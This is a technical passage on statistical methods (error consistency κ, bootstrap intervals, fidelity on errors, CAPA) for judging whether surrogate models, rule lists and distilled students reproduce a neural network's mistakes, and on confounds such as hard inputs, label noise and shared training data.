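The 1,000 test inputs are a sample of the possible inputs, and another sample would give a somewhat different κ. Klein and colleagues found that researchers had often reported error consistency without indicating how large this variation might be. They estimate this variation with a bootstrap, which treats the existing sample as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it.

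For surrogate A, the procedure starts with the 1,000 pairs of outcomes, each recording whether the network and the surrogate were right on one input. A program draws 1,000 pairs at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. It calculates κ for this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The range covered by the middle 95% of these values is a 95% confidence interval. The two outcomes for an input must stay together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap that κ measures.

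The interval can also be calculated with a formula, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that the one in Cohen's original paper was wrong and that influential publications still use it. The corrected large-sample formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives an interval of about 0.40 to 0.58 for surrogate A, so the first decimal place of κ is uncertain even with 1,000 inputs. A bootstrap should give nearly the same interval with this many errors.

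Klein and colleagues use simulation to test whether two models' errors overlap more than those of independent models would. Because the measured accuracies are estimates, the program first draws a plausible accuracy for each model, given the number of inputs it got right. It then simulates independent outcomes at those accuracies and calculates κ. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated κ values at least as far from zero as the measured one.

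Two independent models with 100 and 120 errors would usually share between about 6 and 18 errors, which corresponds to a κ between −0.06 and 0.06. Surrogate B is in the middle of this range, while A, with 60 shared errors, is too far outside it for chance to be a plausible explanation. The range is much wider with fewer inputs. With 160 inputs, the number in two of the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, κ for two independent models with similar, middling accuracies would usually be within about 0.15 of zero.

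A surrogate can pass this test easily. Passing rules out only completely independent errors, which hardly anyone would expect of two competent models. The confidence interval is more useful because it indicates how large the overlap is likely to be, which can be compared with the overlap between the network and other models.

Anyone choosing between two surrogates should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the surrogates' κ values. Because both surrogates answered the same inputs, each bootstrap repetition can resample the inputs once, calculate both κ values on that sample and subtract one from the other. Comparing two separate intervals is less sensitive, because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically clear.

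### How much uncertainty there is in practice

Klein and colleagues used the copying model to simulate pairs of equally accurate models with a true κ of 0.5, and measured how the intervals narrowed as the number of inputs grew. With 400 inputs, the interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide. This is roughly the size of the difference between humans and machines in Model-VS-Human, a 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and others. The intervals were widest for models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

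Estimates of κ were also too low on average when the samples were small and the models very accurate. If a model is 99% accurate, about one in five samples of 160 inputs will contain none of its errors. κ is then 0 if the other model made any errors, however closely the models' errors match over all inputs, and these zeros pull down the average. The bias could make a good surrogate for an accurate network look worse than it is.

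Klein and colleagues then returned to Model-VS-Human. It contains the answers of 52 networks and, in most experiments, four to six people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes. There are 17 kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths, with 160 to 640 images in each condition. The benchmark calculates κ between a network and each person within a condition, then averages over people, over the strengths of each distortion, and over the distortions, in that order. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation for 10,000 bootstrap samples.

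The benchmark's main conclusion, that people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with those of the networks, still held. The order of the networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs that keep their order minus the proportion that swap, to measure how much the ranking changed between bootstrap samples. The average τ was 0.88, which by their definition means a pair had about a 94% chance of keeping its order, not the 88% they report. The broad ranking was therefore quite stable, and the uncertainty was mostly about the order of networks with similar scores.

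The gap between people and networks also needs caution. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies were closer to one another's than to the networks', so we would expect higher values between people anyway because of the limits on κ. Confidence intervals do not remove this effect, because they describe sampling variation.

Their other reanalysis concerned Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain. One of its measures is error consistency with people. Among the 30 networks with the highest consistency, the best was an image network trained with CLIP, a method that learns to match pictures with captions. The intervals for the others were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second. This result is less direct than the one for Model-VS-Human because Brain-Score does not store the networks' individual answers. Klein and colleagues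 had to simulate them with the copying model and assume accuracies in the middle of the possible range. They obtained a lower bound on the uncertainty by choosing the accuracies that gave the narrowest intervals.

They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials for each model or person, aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, staying below 90%, and always reporting a confidence interval. The 75% target is slightly at odds with their recommendation that people should be right half the time. They set it there partly because human participants lose motivation if a task is too hard. Networks and rule lists do not have this problem, so a comparison between them could use harder inputs, as long as those inputs still represent the behaviour that the surrogate is supposed to explain.

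### When the network makes few errors

Many networks for which people want explanations are more than 90% accurate on ordinary inputs. The earlier argument about likelihood ratios implied that each shared error becomes stronger evidence as accuracy rises. There are also fewer of them, and the estimate of κ becomes less precise. The following table uses a standard large-sample approximation for two equally accurate models with a true κ of 0.5:

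| Accuracy of both models | Errors per model in 1,000 inputs | Width of the 95% interval with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a width of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 0.12 | about 380 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.18 | about 800 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.25 | about 1,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.54 | about 7,300 |

The approximation is poor with only 10 errors, but it gives a fair idea of the problem. At 99% accuracy, one more shared error raises κ by about 0.1. If a surrogate shared 5 of the network's 10 errors, κ would be about 0.5, and the data would be compatible with anything from a weak resemblance to a strong one.

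The last column also suggests that the number of errors matters more than the number of inputs. In every row, an interval 0.2 wide requires each model to make between 70 and 100 errors. The rule of thumb of 1,000 trials is therefore more than enough for a network with 75% accuracy and far too low for one with 99%. The network in the previous section's test of GPT-2 circuits was more than 99% accurate, but the test used enough prompts to yield 225 errors.

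A difference in accuracy adds to the difficulty. Suppose that a network makes 10 errors in 1,000 inputs and a simple surrogate makes 30, which most people would consider excellent for a readable model. Even if the surrogate reproduces all ten of the network's errors, κ cannot exceed about 0.49. The copying probability would be about 0.98, because the surrogate fails on every input the network gets wrong and on only 2% of the rest. κ alone would seriously understate the overlap here, though an estimate of the copying probability would depend on just ten network errors.

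The simplest remedy is to add more test inputs when they are easy to produce, as with prompts that a program can generate. Labelled medical images and court records are much harder to obtain. Researchers can instead choose or create harder inputs, for example by blurring photographs until the network makes more mistakes. This gives them more errors to compare, but κ then describes how the models fail on blurred photographs. A surrogate may match the network's errors on blurred photographs but miss its few errors on clear ones, or the reverse, so harder inputs can supplement a large sample of ordinary inputs but cannot fully replace it.

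## Whether the surrogate gives the same wrong answers

Fidelity averages over the inputs that the network gets right and the inputs that it gets wrong. Scoring the two groups separately gives the share of the network's correct outputs that the surrogate matches, and its fidelity on errors, which is the share of the network's errors on which it gives the same wrong output. Overall fidelity weights these figures by the network's accuracy:

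fidelity = accuracy × match on correct outputs + (1 − accuracy) × fidelity on errors.

Suppose a network is 95% accurate, and a surrogate matches 98% of its correct outputs but only 20% of its errors. Fidelity is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.931 + 0.010, or 94.1%. The matched errors contribute one percentage point. If the surrogate matched 80% of the errors instead, fidelity would rise only to 97.1%.

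A device that always returned the true label would match all of the network's correct outputs and none of its errors, so its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy, 95%. That is higher than the surrogate's fidelity, even though the device would contain no information about the network. No such device exists for real tasks, but a very accurate surrogate comes close. Fidelity guarantees that a surrogate reproduces some of the network's errors only when it is higher than the network's accuracy. For example, a surrogate with 97% fidelity disagrees with this network on 3% of inputs. The network is wrong on 5%, so the surrogate must match at least 40% of its errors.

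With two classes, fidelity equals the observed agreement used to compute κ, so fidelity's two parts and the network's accuracy contain the same information as the two-by-two table. Over 1,000 inputs, the surrogate in the example makes 29 errors and shares 10 of them with the network, which gives a κ of about 0.22. The copying probability is the sum of the two parts minus one, or 0.98 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.18. An unrelated model with 29 errors would match about 3% of the network's errors, so the surrogate's 20% is more than chance but far less than a replica would match.

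### Extracted trees and rule lists

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building algorithm, shows how a surrogate can match a network well overall but poorly on the network's errors. At each step, the algorithm expands the branch with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A split can be a condition such as "at least two of these three". A branch stops growing when the network gives the same label to nearly all the inputs that reach it, and in the published experiments the whole tree stopped at 15 splits.

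This score favours large regions. A branch that 40% of inputs reach scores 0.02 if the tree disagrees with the network on 5% of them. A branch that 1% of inputs reach scores at most 0.01, even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of them. If the network's mistakes lie in many small regions, the tree may reach its size limit before it describes them.

Craven and Shavlik did not report fidelity on errors, but the calculation used earlier for the promoter and voting data gives it for all four of their tasks:

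| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity on errors (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 95.9% | about 83% |

On the protein-coding task, the tree matched about 95% of the network's correct outputs but only 58% of its errors. The error figure is the most reliable of the four because the data had 20,000 examples, which gave well over 1,000 errors. On both DNA tasks, a device that returned the true labels would have had higher fidelity than the tree.

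Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured fidelity on errors directly, on the grounds that people often want explanations to debug a model's mistakes. Their method is decompositional, meaning that it builds a rule list from the network's weights. Each unit in the network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so NN2Rules can list the combinations of feature values that activate the unit. It does this layer by layer until it has rules for the final output. In their toy example, a network judges whether tomatoes are ripe by colour and size, and NN2Rules reduces its weights to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

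The full rule list agrees with the network on every possible input, but it can be very long. For a small network with hidden layers of six and three units, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the list had 12,802 rules. Lal and Mithal also tested a pruned list, which kept only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example. They compared the pruned list with a tree that learned from the true labels without using the network, and with a simplified TREPAN tree that learned from the network's labels for the training examples but generated no new inputs.

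The table gives overall fidelity on the test data, followed by fidelity on the network's test errors:

| Task | Network accuracy | Independent tree | TREPAN-style tree | Pruned rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.4% | 94.1% / 83.4% | 94.9% / 85.5% | 99.2% / 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 64.7% | 82.0% / 79.8% | 93.6% / 90.4% | 95.9% / 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.5% / 53.1% |
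| Car acceptability | 96.2% | 93.1% / 46.2% | 95.1% / 38.5% | 94.5% / 53.8% |

Every model in the table was less faithful on the network's errors than overall. All the gaps of more than 40 percentage points were on the nursery and car data, where the network makes so few errors that they barely affect overall fidelity. On the nursery data, the TREPAN-style tree and the pruned list have almost the same overall fidelity, but the tree seems to have matched 28 of the network's errors and the list only 17. These counts are inferred from the percentages, which are consistent with a test set containing only about 32 network errors.

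On the income data, the independent tree matched 83.4% of the network's errors, with a κ of about 0.77, although it was built without any information from the network. Training on the network's labels raised the figure by only two percentage points. Most of the TREPAN-style tree's 85.5% was therefore available from the data alone, so that figure by itself is not strong evidence that the tree captured something particular to this network. On the contraception data, training on the network's labels added about 11 points, which is better evidence that the tree learned something from the network. The percentages for the car data are consistent with only about 13 network errors, so the two trees differ there by a single error.

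Lal and Mithal conclude that surrogates that depend on training data are poorly suited to explaining test errors. Their pruned list supports this, even though its rules came from the network's own weights. On the nursery data, pruning removed just 38 of 280 rules, but the list then disagreed with the network on nearly half of the network's errors and only about 1% of its correct outputs. No training example had used the discarded rules, so many of the network's mistakes must have been on combinations of features missing from the training data. A surrogate that learns or selects its rules from those data has little chance of describing such mistakes. However, the simplified tree is not a fair test of the original TREPAN, which generates inputs partly to fill gaps in the training data.

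### When the wrong answers can differ

When there are many classes, κ does not show whether a surrogate reproduces the network's wrong answers. If a network mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a husky, κ is the same whether the surrogate answers "husky" or "sheep".

Giving the same wrong label as the network is stronger evidence of copying than just being wrong on the same input. With two classes, each shared error was 10 times as likely if the surrogate copied the network as if it was an unrelated model with 90% accuracy. With ten classes, if the unrelated surrogate's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it gives the network's wrong label with probability 0.1 / 9, and the likelihood ratio rises to 90.

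Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive. If unrelated surrogates also chose the same wrong answer at that rate, the ratio would be 10 / 0.87, or about 11.5, and the matching label would add almost no evidence beyond the shared failure. "Husky" is likewise the obvious wrong answer for a wolf, so a match on it is much less informative than a match on "sheep" would be.

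*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer, using large collections of models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some pairs agreed much more often than average. Two Llama models, one of them a version of the other with vision added, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of about 3,000 such questions, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A common origin, or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, seems far more likely than coincidence.

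A rate of this kind covers only the inputs on which both models fail, so it can be high for a surrogate that shares just a few of the network's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by taking all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The level expected by chance depends on how often each model is wrong and on how often other models that get the same question wrong choose the same answer. A wrong option that attracts many models therefore raises the baseline as well as the score. The same baseline would work for a surrogate and a network if someone has run enough other models on the same inputs.

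### CAPA, a version of κ that compares answers

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted κ to distinguish between different wrong answers. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also uses the probabilities that models assign to the possible answers. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different labels although they are nearly identical. Models that give the first option 99% and 51% choose the same label, but with very different confidence.

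Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one input, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. CAPA averages the result over all inputs:

observed agreement = average of Σ p1(option) × p2(option).

Expected agreement comes from two imaginary independent models. Let q1 and q2 be the average probabilities that the real models give to the correct option. Each imaginary model gives the correct option that probability on every input and divides the rest equally among the wrong options, so

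expected agreement = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1).

The last step is the same as for κ:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If a rule list outputs only a label, that label gets probability 1 and the others get 0. When both models are treated this way, q1 and q2 are their accuracies, and with two classes CAPA equals κ.

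The earlier surrogate A, which made 120 errors and shared 60 of the network's 100, shows the difference. Suppose the task has ten classes. Expected agreement is then 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 / 9 ≈ 0.793. If 45 of the 60 shared errors have the same wrong label, observed agreement is (840 + 45) / 1,000 = 0.885, and CAPA is about 0.44.

| Shared errors with the same wrong label | Fidelity on errors | κ | CAPA (labels only) |
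|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 45 of 60 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.23 |

CAPA is still positive in the last row because both models are right on 840 inputs, more than the 792 expected if their errors were independent. A surrogate can therefore have a clearly positive CAPA without reproducing any of the black box's wrong answers, so fidelity on errors is worth reporting as well.

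The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can score a perfect copy well below 1. For example, suppose a two-class network is right on 90% of inputs and always gives 90% probability to the class it chooses. Its agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because two random draws from the same probabilities often differ. The average probability of the correct class is also 0.82, so expected agreement is about 0.705 and CAPA is 0.39. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 and note that it approaches 1 as the models become certain. For a surrogate, it seems better to use labels only, or to report the black-box model's CAPA with itself as the score a perfect copy would get.

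Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They took 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They then calculated each model's average CAPA with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

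Part of the trend might come from the measure, since CAPA rises with confidence even between identical models, and better models may be more confident. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared with the labels-only version and with ordinary error consistency. Goel and colleagues also checked question difficulty and found about the same average similarity at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. But that check averages over all five groups of models. Plotting similarity against accuracy at each level of difficulty would have been a more direct test.

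The paper also makes a small comparison of architectures. Falcon3 Mamba processes text with a different mechanism from the transformer used in most language models. Before instruction tuning, its CAPA was 0.06 with the Falcon3 transformer from the same developer and 0.02 or less with transformers from Meta and Mistral. After instruction tuning, the Falcon3 transformer had a higher CAPA with the Meta and Mistral transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than with Falcon3 Mamba (0.11). With so few models, it is hard to say how much architecture matters. But the broader trend implies that the better a network is, the more of its wrong answers another good model is likely to give, even if nobody trained that model to imitate it.

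### Surrogates trained on the network's outputs

A surrogate trained on the network's outputs can share the network's errors just by memorizing them. A lookup table that stored the network's answer to every training input would reproduce all the network's errors on those inputs, but it would have no answer for any others. A deep decision tree can memorize answers in much the same way. Only errors on inputs the surrogate did not train on can show whether it has learned a rule that leads to the network's mistakes.

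Those inputs should be new to the network as well. Many networks label almost all their own training examples correctly, so a surrogate that learns from those labels is trained on few of the network's errors and may turn out much like a model trained without the network. This probably happened with the nursery data, where the independent tree and the TREPAN-style tree had the same accuracy, fidelity and fidelity on errors. Generated inputs can help the surrogate learn, but they usually have no true labels, so they can't be used to measure fidelity on errors.

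In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher", but research has shown that the imitation can be incomplete. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, began with an easy case. They trained a small teacher network to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples, which gave an accuracy of about 85%, and then trained an identical student network on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of images. The two agreed on more than 99% of test images, so the student must have reproduced more than nine tenths of the teacher's errors.

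Stanton and colleagues could not repeat this with larger networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-56 student agreed with a ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even though a student with the same architecture could in principle match its teacher exactly. When the student had few images to learn from, it was more accurate than its teacher, which they point out is possible only if the student fails to copy the teacher. Adding more images made the student agree with the teacher more often but lowered its accuracy.

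In another experiment, the teachers were groups of networks trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students that learned from the teachers' outputs on the other half agreed with the teachers more often on test images than students that reused the teachers' training images, but they were less accurate. This fits the argument for using new inputs, although the best agreement was only about 85%.

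The main obstacle seems to have been optimisation, the process of adjusting the student's weights. With the smaller ResNet-20, students did not fully match their teachers even on the images used for distillation, where agreement rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, the student still converged to a different solution. With 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement, which shows that a good replica existed but ordinary training did not find it.

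They did not report agreement separately for the teachers' errors. In one experiment, the ResNet-20 teachers averaged 70.5% accuracy and their students agreed with them on 77% of test images, so the students could have reproduced anywhere from about 23% of the errors to all of them. Their most useful check compared each teacher with a student of a different, independently trained teacher. That student often agreed with the teacher almost as much as the teacher's own student did, which means that much of the measured agreement was not specific to the teacher.

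These 2021 results come from image networks that are small by current standards, but later work has found similar gaps. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity was always below 100%, although students with higher fidelity tended to gain more accuracy from distillation when data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a language model student's performance was only weakly related to how closely it matched its teacher. A student's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has copied its teacher. A readable surrogate, such as a short rule list, may also be unable to represent the network's rule at all.

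### When the surrogate is more accurate than the network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) distilled networks into rule sets with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate rule sets. In each of 200 generations, it keeps those that match the network's outputs most often, then recombines and alters them. For each of three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, they trained networks on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and held back the patients with extreme values as out-of-distribution inputs.

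On those patients, the rule sets were more accurate than the networks they imitated in seven of the nine comparisons. The largest differences were substantial:

| Out-of-distribution patients | Network | Rules evolved on true labels | Rules evolved on network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% split | 75.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Heart disease, 95% split | 71.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Diabetes, 80% split | 69.2% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

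Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rule sets capture general principles while the networks also fit noise. Rules evolved directly on the true labels beat the networks in five of the nine comparisons, so some of the advantage probably comes from using simple rules, whatever labels they are trained on.

They describe the result as making the network explainable, but they report accuracy against the true labels, not fidelity on errors. The accuracies still set an upper limit on that fidelity. In the breast cancer comparison, the network was wrong on 24.1% of the extreme patients and the rule set on 9.1%, so the rule set could have reproduced at most 38% of the network's errors. The limit is about 51% for heart disease. For diabetes, the accuracies are too close for the limit to be informative.

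Another of their experiments may support the opposite conclusion. They evolved rule sets on randomly generated inputs labelled by the network, as someone without the original data would have to do. Accuracy on ordinary test patients fell in all nine cases. Kodavanti and colleagues think this happened because the random inputs covered regions where the network was inaccurate, and the rules adapted to its behaviour there. If so, these less accurate rule sets may have described the network better, but checking this would require measuring their fidelity on the network's errors.

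Correcting the network's errors makes a surrogate more accurate but less faithful to the network. A hospital that replaced its breast cancer network with the rule set would probably make fewer mistakes on patients with extreme values. If it kept the network and used the rule set to predict the network's mistakes on those patients, it would miss at least six in ten of them.

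## Shared errors without shared logic, and the controls they require

A surrogate can reproduce most of a network's errors without containing any information about the network, as the independent tree did on Lal and Mithal's income data. The overlap must then come from something else, such as difficult inputs, mistakes in the labels, or the models' training data.

### Hard inputs

Some inputs are hard for almost any model. Suppose that 80% of the inputs in a test are easy, and models get them right 98% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and models get them right only 40% of the time. Two models make independent errors within each group, so once we know that an input is hard, learning that one model failed on it tells us nothing about the other. Over 1,000 inputs, the expected results are:

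| | Inputs | Errors per model | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 72.3 |

Both models are 86.4% accurate. If their errors were independent over the whole test, they would share about 18.5 errors, so κ is (72.3 − 18.5) / (136 − 18.5), or about 0.46. Surrogate A, which shared 60 of its network's 100 errors, had a κ of 0.49, so two models with nothing in common except the test could have a κ almost as high.

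κ is 0 among the easy inputs and 0 among the hard ones, and becomes positive only when we pool them. In the pooled data, one model's failure makes it more likely that the input was hard, and therefore more likely that the other model failed too.

There is a simple formula for any spread of difficulty. Let e be the probability that a model gets a particular input wrong. (A trained model normally gives the same answer every time, so this probability describes the range of models that someone might have trained.) If both models have the same e on each input and otherwise err independently, then

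κ = variance of e / [average e × (1 − average e)].

In the example this is 0.0538 / 0.1175, which is again 0.46. Under these assumptions, κ measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty. It is 0 if all inputs are equally hard, and 1 if a model is certain to get some inputs wrong and certain to get the rest right.

### Wrong labels and noisy targets

If a test label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is scored as wrong. Two flawless models would share all of these "errors" and make no others, so κ would be 1 however differently they worked. These shared errors are actually shared correct answers, so, like other shared correct answers, they are only weak evidence of shared reasoning.

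The effect is still large when the models are imperfect. Suppose a task has two classes, 5% of the test labels are wrong, and two models each make genuine errors on 5% of inputs, independently of each other. Each model then appears to make 95 errors in 1,000 inputs, and the two share about 47.5 of them, compared with 9 expected by chance. κ is about 0.45, although the genuine errors are unrelated. Even in a task with more classes, comparing the models' answers would not reveal the problem, because both models give the true answer, and therefore agree, on most of the mislabelled inputs.

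Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, cite an estimate that around 6% of ImageNet's test images have wrong labels. These images could account for up to a quarter of the apparent errors of a network that scores 76%, and more than half for one that scores 90%.

A similar problem arises when models predict a number. The residual is the recorded target minus a model's prediction, so any noise in the target enters both models' residuals. If the noise has variance N, each model's own error has variance M, and the noise and the two errors are independent, the residuals have a correlation of N / (N + M). If N equals M, the residuals of two unrelated models have a correlation of 0.5.

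Quirks in the human ratings may have inflated one of the results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves as a standard. The residuals of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. If the models' own errors were independent, the quirks in the human ratings would need about 1.9 times the variance of those errors to produce the whole correlation. That seems possible, since the researchers acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 0.65 comes from the models.

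### Shared training data and shared cues

Models trained on the same data often fail on the same inputs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other image networks. Their main comparison included only networks with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy explain little of the result. They counted the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This count was lowest for retrained copies of the ResNet-50, higher for networks with different training settings, higher still for those with different architectures or training objectives, and highest for those trained on other datasets.

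ALIGN, a network trained on a different dataset with a different objective, was at the far end of this range. ALIGN was 75.5% accurate and the ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate, but combining their predictions gave 83.4%. If the combination is right only where at least one of the two is right, both were wrong on at most 16.6% of images, and their κ was at most about 0.59. Another such network, a version of CLIP, was better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's training images came from a separate collection. Networks trained on different data often had different objectives too, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the data.

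Training data can also contain a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in those data but isn't a reliable sign of it. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to move. The machine prints a small mark on each image, and a network learns to treat the mark as a sign of disease. A surrogate trained on the same images may learn this too. Both will then diagnose disease in a patient without it who was X-rayed with the portable machine.

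In this case the shared errors reveal shared logic, even if the surrogate never learned from the network's outputs, because both decision rules depend on the mark. The deciding condition is that changing the cue alone would change both models' outputs in the same way. A wrong test label can't meet this condition because the models never receive it as an input.

Two models can also share errors when they use different cues that often mislead for the same patients. Patients who need the portable machine usually lie down for the X-ray, so the surrogate might rely on their posture while the network relies on the mark. Suppose that each cue agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients, and that both mislead for 60 patients in 1,000. The two models then share 60 of their 100 errors and have a κ of (60 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.56. In the earlier calculation, κ was 0 only because the two features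 misled independently. Erasing the mark from the images would change the network's answers but not the surrogate's.

### High consistency between image networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to sixteen convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. CNNs find patterns by sliding small filters across an image. In three tests, the networks and ten people sorted altered images into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The tests used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. For cue-conflict images, the reported accuracies count only the shape as correct. A fourth test used ordinary ImageNet photographs and the answers of two people.

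In all three tests with altered images, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Meding and colleagues report an average κ between networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67. The highest value for any pair was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same family were somewhat more consistent on average, but architecture mattered surprisingly little.

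Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, which its designers built as a model of vision in primates. It is a recurrent network, meaning that some of its connections form loops, and at the time it had the leading score on Brain-Score, the benchmark of resemblance to the brain. On the cue-conflict images, the average values were:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
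| AlexNet (a CNN from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

"Beyond accuracy" concluded that CORnet-S behaves much like an ordinary ResNet-50 and probably uses a very different strategy from the human brain. The comparison with ResNet-50 is fair, because both networks had an accuracy of 18%. The comparison with people is much less fair, because people were far more accurate, which limits their average κ (agreement beyond chance) with either network to about 0.12. The average κ between CORnet-S and people was 0.066, more than half of that maximum. Two people had an average κ of 0.331, but the maximum possible for them was also much higher.

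This limit cannot explain everything, because Geirhos and colleagues judged the difference between people and networks to be just as great on the ordinary photographs, where both were right about 96% of the time. But with so few errors and only two people, those values must be imprecise.

Some of the overlap on the cue-conflict images probably comes from a shared cue. Standard ImageNet networks rely mostly on texture, while people rely mostly on shape. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21%, meaning it chose the shape in 21% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. Another network, trained on images with altered textures, had a shape bias of 81%, and its κ with people was 0.195. This supports the view that errors can reveal which cue a model uses. However, the second network almost certainly also gave more correct answers, which would raise its highest possible κ, so the change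 of cue may not explain the whole increase.

### Similar strategies or the same hard images

Geirhos and colleagues inferred from the high values between networks that the CNNs seem to implement fairly similar strategies. The networks might instead fail together because the same images are hard for all of them.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent, giving a κ of about 0.6. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. If their errors had been independent, neither outcome would be expected even once in 50,000 images.

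Mania and colleagues considered a simple model in which every network gets the easy images right and the networks err independently on the rest. If 65% of images are easy and each network gets 69% of the others wrong, the model reproduces both the average accuracy and the 85% agreement without assuming any similarity in strategy. But it does not fit the full pattern, because it predicts that all 66 networks would be right on 65% of images and almost never all wrong on the same image. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that errors on the harder images were not independent.

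A finer scale of difficulty would fit better, but it might fit even if the models shared strategies. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that if the models in a large collection were interchangeable, with no pair or group overlapping more than any other, some spread of difficulty could always account for their results. High average overlap therefore does not show whether models share strategies or only hard inputs. Finding that some pairs overlapped more than others on the same inputs would be more informative.

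Difficulty may also depend on more than the images. *Let's Agree to Agree*, by Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, measured how early in training each ImageNet image became easy for a group of networks, scoring each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. In other tests, nearly the same test images were easy for groups trained on separate parts of a training set, so the order did not depend on the particular training examples.

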